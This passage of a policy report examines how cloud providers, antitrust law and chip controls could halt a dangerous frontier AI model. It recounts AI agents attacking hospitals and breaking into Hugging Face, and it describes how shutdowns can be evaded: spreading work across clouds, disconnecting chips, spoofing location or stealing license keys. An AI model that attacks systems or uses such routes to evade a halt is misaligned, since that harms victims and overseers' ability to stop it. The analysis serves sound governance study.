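Providers already do some of this work for other purposes. Heim and colleagues cite, for example, laws that require them to detect and report child sexual abuse material. But a provider's roles as securer and enforcer can conflict in an emergency. A securer tries to keep essential services running, and Heim and colleagues worry about attacks that could take down dozens of these services across a country. An enforcer might have to take down the same services to stop the model they depend on.

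The simplest part of verification is checking a customer's identity, which a cloud provider can do by asking for company documents, much as a bank does. But the provider may know nothing about the customer's own users, and stopping service for only some of them can require knowing who they are. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that Anthropic had to disable its two export-controlled models for everyone in June 2026 because it could not separate foreign users from American ones. A cloud provider, one step further from those users, would have found this even harder.

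Workload classification means identifying the kind of job a customer is running without reading the customer's data. A traditional training run produces heavy, regular traffic between accelerators, while serving a chatbot produces traffic that rises and falls with the number of users. Providers already have most of the technical data for this, but Heim and colleagues listed unsolved problems, such as making the classification hard to fool and finding measurable signs that correspond to actual danger.

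Compute accounting estimates how much calculation a job has used. The provider multiplies the number of accelerators by their top speed, the share of that speed in use, and the running time. The 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Suppose a customer runs 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent of their top speed. They would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

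The provider knows the number of accelerators and the hours from its billing records, but it has to estimate the 40 percent. If the true figure were 20 percent, the run would need about 58 days. A rule about very large training runs can tolerate an error of that size, since the provider would still know that this customer was near the threshold.

These methods are much less useful for deciding when to halt a job, because they show that it is large but not whether it is dangerous. An attack by a group of agents can be a small part of a developer's normal computing load.

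Encryption can hide even more from the provider. Ordinary encryption protects stored files and data in transit, but a machine has to decrypt data before it can work on it. Confidential computing also protects data during that work by keeping it encrypted in memory and letting only protected parts of the chip read it. Even an administrator at the cloud company can't easily see it. The provider can still see which machines are on, how long they run and how much data moves in and out, and it can still turn them off.

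Heim and colleagues suggested that, with further research, customers could use confidential computing to prove specific facts, such as having run a particular safety test, without revealing their code or data. A regulator could then learn more than a provider can see today. Such a proof would be most useful before a model's release, because nobody is likely to wait for one during an attack.

Since the paper was published in 2024, the line between training and running a model has blurred, because developers now do much more training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. This training includes a lot of ordinary model use, so it can look to a provider like a public service. The most pressing risks have also shifted. The paper concentrated on finding very large training runs, which take weeks, whereas the agents of July 2026 did their damage within days. The paper also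 described exclusive partnerships between leading developers and single hyperscalers, but OpenAI has since ended its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, and a provider that hosts only part of a developer's work can't see the rest.

### How the largest developers spread their computing

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. In January 2025 it gave up exclusivity over new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft new business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

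OpenAI and Anthropic each now have at least four large suppliers. The figures below come from the companies' announcements and from Anthropic's 2026 prospectus.

| Developer | Supplier | Commitment | Date of agreement or filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Another $250 billion of Azure services | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts of additional data-center capacity | July 2025 |
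| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years | November 2025 |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion in total | September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion through April 2036 | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Google | Up to one million of Google's AI chips | October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion of Azure services | November 2025 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | About $3.1 billion a month once all capacity is delivered | October 2026 |

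We can't calculate from these numbers what share of either company's computing each supplier hosts, because they cover different periods and some of the capacity didn't exist when the companies signed. Shares of capacity could also mislead, because developers use different suppliers for different work. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* describes AWS as Anthropic's primary training partner, so a halt by AWS might disrupt Anthropic's next model more than its current service.

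Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to spread their work like this. One supplier may not have enough chips, and a customer with alternatives can bargain for better prices and survive an outage. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) notes that large data centers have backup systems that preserve work when something fails. These systems also reduce the effect of a deliberate halt.

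The EU's Data Act makes it easier for customers to change cloud providers. Its switching rules, which have applied since September 2025, limit the notice that a provider can demand from a departing customer to two months. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From January 12, 2027, it can't charge for switching, except for services built mostly to one customer's specifications.

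The Data Act protects customers in the EU, so it will matter more for a European start-up's cloud contracts than for OpenAI's American ones. It should gradually make such a start-up less dependent on any one cloud provider. It does nothing to speed up an emergency move, because even the standard process can take three months. Engineers may also have to adapt the start-up's software to different chips.

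A developer also cannot count on finding spare machines. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that the United States needs redundant data centers to keep AI running through disruptions, but that demand for AI computing exceeds supply. If one large supplier cut off a developer, the others probably could not replace all the lost capacity quickly. The developer would have to choose what to keep running on its remaining machines.

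### What one provider's halt would achieve

Suppose a developer divides its capacity among four providers, with 40 percent at the largest. If that provider halts everything it hosts, the other 60 percent keeps running. Losing 40 percent would badly disrupt a public service with little spare capacity, but a dangerous model that the developer runs at all four providers would still be available at the other three.

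A halt affects a single training run very differently, because developers usually keep most of the run with one provider so that the accelerators can exchange data quickly enough. The largest provider, with 40 percent of the developer's capacity, can stop the entire run if it hosts all of it, but its halt has no direct effect if other providers host the run.

Suppose a shutdown works only if all four providers act, and each has an 80 percent chance of acting in time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four act is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The chance that at least three act is about 82 percent, and the chance that at least one acts is 99.84 percent.

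An 80 percent chance that each provider acts is generous, because a provider may have no clear right to suspend service without an official order, as in CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI. At 50 percent each, the chance that all four act falls to about 6 percent.

The assumption that the four providers would act independently is also doubtful. All of them would read the same news and might receive the same request from a government. Public proof of an attack would make each of them more likely to act, while an ambiguous warning would make them all hesitate. A provider that saw a competitor suspend the developer could more easily justify doing the same, though it might instead see a chance to win the developer's business.

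Suppose the evidence is clear in 70 percent of emergencies, and each of four providers then has a 95 percent chance of acting. In the other 30 percent, the evidence is unclear and each has a 45 percent chance. Each provider still acts 80 percent of the time overall. If the four acted independently at that rate, there would be a 41 percent chance that all of them act and a 0.16 percent chance that none do. Because they tend to act or fail to act in the same emergencies, the chance that all four act is instead about 58 percent, and the chance that none do is about 2.7 percent, roughly 17 times as high.

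Suppose each of the four providers would fail to act in 20 percent of emergencies. If they always made the same decision, the chance of a complete halt would be 80 percent. If no two ever failed in the same emergency, there would be a gap in 80 percent of emergencies, and the chance of a complete halt would be only 20 percent. We can therefore infer little about how reliable the providers are together from how reliable each one is. They could improve the odds by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify a halt, if competition law allows it.

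## Competition law and joint halts

American competition law poses little risk to a cloud provider that decides on its own to suspend a developer, but a real risk to providers that agree to do it together. A joint refusal by competitors to deal with someone is known as a group boycott, and courts have condemned some of these without asking whether the motive was good. Providers still have an obvious reason to coordinate, because a developer that rents from several clouds can keep running unless most of them act.

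The main American statute, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, bans contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. A business harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses.

### Acting alone, in parallel or by agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court confirmed that a company may generally choose its own customers and announce in advance when it will refuse them. AWS could therefore suspend, on its own, a start-up whose agent was attacking a hospital without breaking section 1, even though Amazon also sells AI models. Section 2, which deals with monopolies, could still apply if a dominant company cut off a rival to protect its position.

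Several providers may also halt service at the same time without agreeing to. Suppose a hospital publishes proof that a developer's agents are attacking it, and three cloud providers read it and suspend the developer within the hour. This is lawful if each provider decided for itself. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff can't base a case on parallel conduct alone and needs facts that suggest an agreement. Such facts include calls between executives and behavior that would make little business sense for a company acting alone. The second is a risk for the providers, because giving up tens of millions of dollars a day is easier to explain if a company knows its competitors won't take the business. Each provider would want to record its own reasons at the time it decides.

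An agreement doesn't have to be written down or enforceable. If one executive proposes a suspension by telephone and the others accept, they have made an agreement.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge agreements in two ways. They condemn some kinds, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, outright, or "per se," without examining the effects. They judge the rest under the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts can take either approach to a group boycott.

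### Three Supreme Court cases

The most troublesome precedent for cloud providers is *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Makers of original women's clothing refused to sell to shops that also stocked cheap copies, and their guild sent inspectors into stores and ran its own tribunals. The guild argued that it was protecting manufacturers, workers and customers from design piracy, but the Court held that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been right to refuse to hear evidence of this. The Court added that even if copying were illegal in every state, the manufacturers could not band together to punish it. Cloud providers that jointly cut off a developer for breaking the law would face the same objection, that enforcing the law is not their job.

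In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense for a restriction on competition. The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court held that under the rule of reason, a defendant may argue that a restriction helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. It added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. Cloud providers therefore could not successfully defend a joint halt by arguing that powerful AI is too dangerous for an open market.

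*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) is more helpful to companies that agree to a joint halt. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because such cooperatives can lower costs and need rules for their members. It would have been automatically illegal only if there were further factors, such as market power or exclusive control over something rivals need to compete. A year later, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court said it had generally reserved automatic illegality for cases in which powerful firms boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor.

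### Three clouds on the telephone

Suppose a developer's AI agents are attacking hospitals from machines at three cloud providers. Executives of the three providers agree by telephone to suspend the developer for 72 hours. Two of the providers sell models that compete with the developer's, while the third only rents out machines.

The developer would have a good case. The call is direct evidence of an agreement among competitors. These competitors are withholding computing that the developer needs and can't quickly replace, and two of them stand to gain if its customers switch. Investments in AI companies add to the suspicion. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter commentary by aicentral, puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 percent, so Microsoft could profit from a halt at Anthropic through OpenAI as well as through its own products.

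The cloud providers would reply that they were stopping an attack from their own machines, and that a suspension by only one of them would have been useless because the agents could have carried on elsewhere. Unlike the engineers' argument, this one doesn't depend on competition being bad. The short duration of the halt also helps their case, since the developer is back in business on the fourth day, though it may have lost some customers.

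A court would probably weigh the halt's effects rather than condemn it outright, given how far the Supreme Court has narrowed outright condemnation, but the cloud providers couldn't count on that. They would do best to stop only the machines involved in the attack and to let the halt expire unless each provider separately chose to extend it. If one of them spent the three days selling its own model to the developer's customers, that would look terrible in court. If they refused to restore service until the developer delayed its next model, they would be deciding what a competitor may sell, which would put them in the same legal position as the engineers.

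The potential damages are large enough to make a cautious general counsel refuse to join a joint halt. A developer with Anthropic's revenue of about $127 million a day would lose about the same amount in total if a third of its sales stopped for three days. Damages would be three times the lost profit, or about $190 million if half of the lost revenue would have been profit. The developer could collect the whole amount from any one of the three clouds.

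### Orders, shared evidence and advance clearance

Under a binding government order, each cloud provider suspends the developer to obey the law rather than to keep a promise to its competitors. A government request gives much weaker protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up gasoline prices, but the Court held that informal approval would have given them no immunity. If an agency asks several cloud providers to suspend a developer, each may decide for itself whether to comply, but they shouldn't agree on a response with each other.

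Competing providers may jointly ask the government to order a halt. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), courts have protected competitors who petition the government together from antitrust liability, even if their motives are selfish, unless the petition is a sham. A joint petition would suit a provider like CoreWeave, which already needs a binding order before it can suspend OpenAI's service over an attack.

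Cloud providers can also share evidence without deciding jointly how to respond. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that competitors could exchange properly limited information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk, and Congress gave such sharing legal protection in 2015. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement concerned technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not output or business plans. So one provider could tell the others which stolen credentials the agents were using, and each could then decide for itself what to do. This is probably the most useful option in an emergency, because it requires no permission and makes parallel action more likely.

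For a firmer arrangement, the cloud providers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They would describe their plan in writing, and the department would say whether it currently intends to challenge it. The letter wouldn't bind a court or stop a private lawsuit, but a judge might find it persuasive. During the 2020 pandemic, the department and the FTC aimed to answer urgent health and safety requests within seven days of receiving all the information they needed. OpenAI's agents finished breaking into Hugging Face in five days, so the cloud providers would have to submit their plan before any attack. It would set out the evidence they would require, the machines they would stop and the time limit. They could make the plan easier to approve by agreeing only on the evidence and leaving each company free to decide whether to act.

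### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets competitors cooperate under government supervision for national defense. The process, which Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* describes, works roughly as follows:

1. The president, or an official with delegated authority, finds a threat to national defense and starts the process. Companies can lobby for this but can't do it themselves.
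2. A sponsoring agency consults industry and announces meetings, which are public unless defense or confidentiality requires otherwise.
3. The agency works out an agreement and more specific plans of action, with help from the Department of Homeland Security and the antitrust agencies.
4. The attorney general consults the FTC chairman and decides whether the agreement is necessary for national defense and whether a less restrictive alternative would do.
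5. The government ordinarily publishes the agreement. Companies may then act within its terms, and the attorney general reports on it every year to Congress and the president.

The protection covers actions that comply with the agreement and are not intended to violate antitrust law. No published court decision has tested its limits. The statute also gives companies a defense against breach-of-contract claims if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out an approved agreement during an emergency. This defense could matter as much to a cloud provider as the antitrust protection, because a suspension can be lawful under the Sherman Act and still break a contract.

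Nobody could complete this process during an attack. In the pandemic, President Trump delegated the necessary authority on March 27, 2020, and an agreement on medical supplies took effect on August 17, nearly five months later. But the government could approve an agreement before it is needed. Section 708 is still usable, since the second Trump administration has used it for nuclear fuel and, in June 2026, authorized its use for munitions. Both programs were meant to increase supply, however. It would be much harder politically for an attorney general to find that cutting off an American AI company serves national defense, as the law would require.

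### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is broader than section 1 in one respect, because it also covers "concerted practices," in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Cloud providers that discussed their intentions on a call and then all suspended the same developer could violate it even if none of them had promised anything.

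It also sets out a defense for companies. They must show that their agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, and that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must restrict competition no more than necessary and must not eliminate it from a substantial part of the market. A 72-hour halt could plausibly meet these last two conditions. The benefit is harder to show, because stopping an attack prevents harm without obviously improving production, and the hospitals it protects may not be the cloud providers' customers. As in the United States, companies face less legal risk if a binding order leaves them no choice.

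### When developers agree to slow down

Most of the antitrust debate in 2026 has been about developers slowing their own work. In a September 12 essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for frontier developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits, possibly including limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI. He wrote that the government would need to “issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations,” according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

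When AI developers agree to slow down together, every company has agreed to the delay, and the likely plaintiffs are customers who get worse products. When cloud providers jointly suspend a developer, they stop another company's business, and that developer has both a large loss and the money to sue. But a suspension responds to a particular attack and ends within days, while a slowdown could hold back a whole market for years. Holland & Knight think no safety argument is likely to save an agreement that a court sees as a bare restriction on output. They think a court would view joint funding of safety research very differently if each company still set its own schedule.

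Within a week, on September 18, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paid subscribers. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the reply from OpenAI's Sam Altman as an acceptance, and they cite the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety fears are fake, and *Professional Engineers* doesn't require them to.

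The lawsuit's weak point is whether the companies agreed to slow down at all. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, describes these talks as apparently about safety cooperation and not a broader slowdown. Still, a cloud provider that suspended a developer and publicly urged its competitors to follow would give a plaintiff the same kind of evidence as in this lawsuit.

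Antitrust officials were cool toward an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, whom the attorney general would have to consult on any section 708 agreement, said that regulation combined with an exemption “sure sounds like moat-digging.” Two Biden-era enforcers, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also thought existing law was adequate. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming, saying on September 17 that the administration was considering updating the 2014 guidance and that any frontier lab could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

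Critics on the left and right saw self-interest in the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that pacing would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. This is a serious objection to a long slowdown, but it has less force against a three-day halt during an attack, which would do little to keep newcomers out.

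Most antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance, including prompt business review letters. One warned that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. Miller is more optimistic in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* and thinks existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has proposed a safe harbor for joint research below a 25 percent market share, but that would be little use to the three largest cloud providers acting together.

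By the end of November, Amodei was focusing on legislation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. If Congress did that, companies could slow down because the law required it, without having to make an agreement with each other.

A private pacing agreement would be hardest to defend if cloud providers enforced it. If the leading developers set a speed limit and the clouds cut off any developer that exceeded it, including one that had never signed, the arrangement would closely resemble the dressmakers' guild. A group of competitors would write the rules, look for violators and use control over supply to punish them. Google and Amazon could be on both sides, as developers that set the limit and as clouds that enforced it.

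## Remote control of AI chips

A chipmaker usually has less power over a running model than a cloud operator, because it gives up control of its chips when it sells them. Nvidia can help customers show where some of their chips are and prove that the chips are genuine, but it says it can't switch them off. Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips, and one congressman plans a bill that would stop advanced chips from running without a valid license.

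Public debate often treats these measures as one technology. They involve four separate capabilities, and only an off switch could stop a model quickly.

| Capability | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a running model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where a chip is | Optional for most Nvidia customers, soon compulsory for some | None |
| Verifying which chip it is and whether anyone has tampered with it | Available on Nvidia's two newest generations | None |
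| Refusing updates or support | Possible now | Slow decline |
| Switching the chip off | Only proposed, and Nvidia says its chips have no such switch | A halt at once or after a delay, depending on the design |

If Nvidia refused a customer new drivers, security fixes and repairs, the customer's chips would keep running on the software they already have. The cluster would become less secure and would shrink as parts failed, but even if 5 percent of its chips failed each year, 95 percent would still work a year later. Nvidia could in theory write an update that disabled chips, but it couldn't make a customer install it, and releasing it would make customers distrust every later update.

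### Where a chip is

A server can estimate the maximum distance to a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fiber. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the whole route was fiber. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to answer.

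An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it look closer. Suppose a customer says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip isn't in Shanghai, but a reply after 40 milliseconds proves little, since the chip could be in Shanghai or the network could be slow. Servers in several cities can narrow down the chip's location, because it must be within range of all of them.

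Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the data centers just across the Malaysian border. A signal in fiber travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small network delay can distort the estimate.

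### Which chip is answering

Timing shows only that some computer near the server has replied. A smuggler could send the chips to Shanghai and leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply in their place. Attestation, in which a chip cryptographically proves its identity and what software it runs, can prevent this.

Nvidia described its version in a technical post in May 2026. A program on the customer's server collects measurements of the chip's state, and the chip signs them using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. Nvidia's service then compares the measurements with the values expected for an untampered chip and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips.

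The server can tie a location check to one chip by sending it a new random number to sign. The computer in Kuala Lumpur can't produce the signature, because the signing key never leaves the chip. It could forward the number to the chip in Shanghai, but the round trip would add about 25 milliseconds and expose the smuggler.

Nvidia hasn't fully explained how it combines the two methods. In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia's location feature relied on the chips' confidential-computing functions and on delays in communication with Nvidia-run servers. Any such system depends on keeping each chip's key secret, because anyone who extracted the key could impersonate the chip from anywhere. A chip that never connects to the internet can't respond to the servers.

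### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tool for these checks is Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor the health of their chips. Nvidia said then that the service was opt-in, that customers would install it themselves, and that it could read data from the chips but not change how they work. The program that runs on customers' servers is open source, so they can check these claims about what it does. The service became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

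On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. This is a small share of the chips in use. Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceX, alone has about twice as many.

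Nvidia has given no start date and disclosed no penalty for neoclouds that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling them chips, which may be enough to make them comply. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, who said that if promising to install the tool helped his customers get approved for chips, “by all means, we're going to do it.”

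A smuggler would presumably not install the tool on diverted chips. But if a neocloud bought 10,000 chips and enrolled only 8,000, Nvidia could ask where the other 2,000 were.

The requirement does little to help anyone halt a frontier model. It doesn't apply to American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, which host most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's known capacity. Nvidia also couldn't switch off chips that it discovered had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

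### Nvidia's case against off switches

Nvidia rejected an off switch in August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible backdoors. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that its GPUs “do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors.” Nvidia argues that a built-in switch would give hackers a single point of attack on machines that include hospital scanners and air-traffic systems. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with a backdoor that let the US government read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the backdoor damaged users' trust.

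The security argument is good, especially against a secret switch that works on every chip. It's weaker against a mechanism whose design is public and which customers accept when they buy the chip. Nvidia tries to address this case by comparing a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It doesn't object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them. But a switch the customer controls doesn't help when the customer refuses to shut down the AI.

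Fleet Intelligence is consistent with Nvidia's statement, since it can't disable anything. But some customers must now use it, and Nvidia had distinguished acceptable software from dangerous hardware by calling the software optional. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose a shutdown switch, because foreign buyers may not want chips that an American company could turn off.

### The Chip Security Act

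Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring on exported advanced AI chips that can prevent their diversion to countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard.

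Infobae, relaying an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the bill would accept inspections or sworn statements from companies instead of timing signals. A signal from the chip would be the hardest to evade, and CSET concluded in September 2026 that it would also be the cheapest.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had objected in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were new, untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account easier to believe and, at least for the newest chips, makes the infeasibility claim look weak.

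As of December 4, 2026, the act was close to becoming law. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the act needed from lawmakers to be included in the final version. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected to release the defense bill within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, as Congress has done every year for half a century.

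If the act passes, it will let the government locate chips but not disable them. It will cover only chips sent abroad, not those in the American data centers where OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work.

### Licenses that expire

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, drawing on the same interview, reports that a chip would need a valid license to run at all. Foster had not yet introduced the bill, so it's unclear who would issue the licenses, how long they would last or whether chips already sold would need them.

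In 2024 papers cited by Barnett and colleagues, researchers were already proposing hardware that enforces rules on its own use. One way to do this is with a renewable license. A protected part of the chip would hold a digital license, signed by its issuer, with an expiry date. If the chip didn't get a newly signed license before that date, it would stop or run much more slowly.

The issuer could be the chipmaker, a regulator or both. If each renewal needed both signatures, either of them could stop the chip by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, both would have to refuse, which would protect customers better against a mistake or an abuse but make a halt harder to bring about.

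An owner can block a remote off command by disconnecting the chip from the internet. An expiring license avoids this problem because a disconnected chip can't renew its license and will eventually stop working.

Waiting for chip licenses to expire could take too long in an emergency. If every license lasts 30 days and renewal dates are spread evenly, an issuer that refuses all renewals from the start of an attack would stop one-thirtieth of the chips each day. After five days, the time OpenAI's agents needed to break into Hugging Face, only one-sixth of the chips would have stopped, and the developer could have moved its agents to the rest. If all the licenses expired on the same date, every chip would stop at once, but possibly not until 30 days after the decision to refuse renewals.

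Licenses of this length would be more useful against smuggling, because few buyers would pay much for a chip that might stop within a month. They could also help enforce a long-term ban on dangerous training.

To work as an emergency stop, licenses would have to last hours or less. Signing them would be easy, since renewing a million chips every hour takes only about 280 signatures a second, but reliability would be harder. If licenses lasted one hour, a two-hour fault at the issuer would stop every chip, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. With 30-day licenses that chips renewed a week early, the issuer could be offline for several days without stopping any chips. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure therefore applies much more strongly to short licenses. An attacker could shut down lawful users by disrupting the issuer, or keep banned chips running by stealing its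 signing key.

The technology is also immature. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware that monitors or restricts its own use their lowest grade for readiness, meaning that it had no working prototypes. They gave hardware-based location tracking the same grade, which now looks out of date for Nvidia's newest chips. Controls at the data center level got their highest grade, so a government that wanted a working off switch soon would do better to start with data centers than with chips.

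Licenses would probably apply only to chips made after the rule took effect, but the unlicensed older chips would matter less over time. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing capacity will grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, older chips would make up at most a tenth of the total two years after the rule took effect.

### What a chipmaker could do today

For now, chipmakers' power comes mainly from controlling future supply. Nvidia can stop shipments quickly and on a large scale. As American export controls tightened, it reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Nvidia can also influence how customers use chips they already own. It has limited the share of their GPUs that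 cloud companies may rent out for Chinese AI development, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*.

A refusal to supply chips takes effect slowly. If a developer's computing grew tenfold every two years and Nvidia stopped all new chips, the developer would miss only about 1.6 percent growth in the first five days. After three months, it would have about a quarter less computing than it had planned, but no less than on the day the supply stopped. Intermediaries can also weaken a refusal. Investigators for Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center, and their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

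Nvidia might get faster results by threatening the cloud companies that host a developer. CoreWeave's business depends on getting each new generation of Nvidia chips, so it could act within days if Nvidia threatened to stop supplying it while it served a particular developer. If that developer were OpenAI, CoreWeave would have to choose between losing its most important supplier and breaking its contract with OpenAI, which doesn't let it suspend service for this reason. Nvidia would also risk a lawsuit for using its dominant position to cut off another company's customer.

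Nvidia would also have to know that something was wrong. Fleet Intelligence collects data on power, temperature, errors and how busy the chips are, most of which a cloud provider can already see. If a victim or a government alerted Nvidia to an attack, Nvidia would still have to persuade a host to act, and contacting the host directly would probably have been faster.

Even complete control over Nvidia's chips wouldn't give anyone control over frontier AI, because Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, also offer their own chips. If every Nvidia chip stopped working, Anthropic would lose the capacity it rents from SpaceX but could probably keep much of the rest. OpenAI appears to depend more heavily on Nvidia and would lose more of its capacity.

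Google and Amazon mostly keep the chips they design and rent them out through their own clouds. As cloud operators, they can already shut off a customer's computing, so they would gain little from an off switch in the chip. Since Google also supplies the computing for its own Gemini models, the only outside suppliers that could interrupt Gemini within hours are the network carriers and the electricity company.

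## Reactions to vendor off switches

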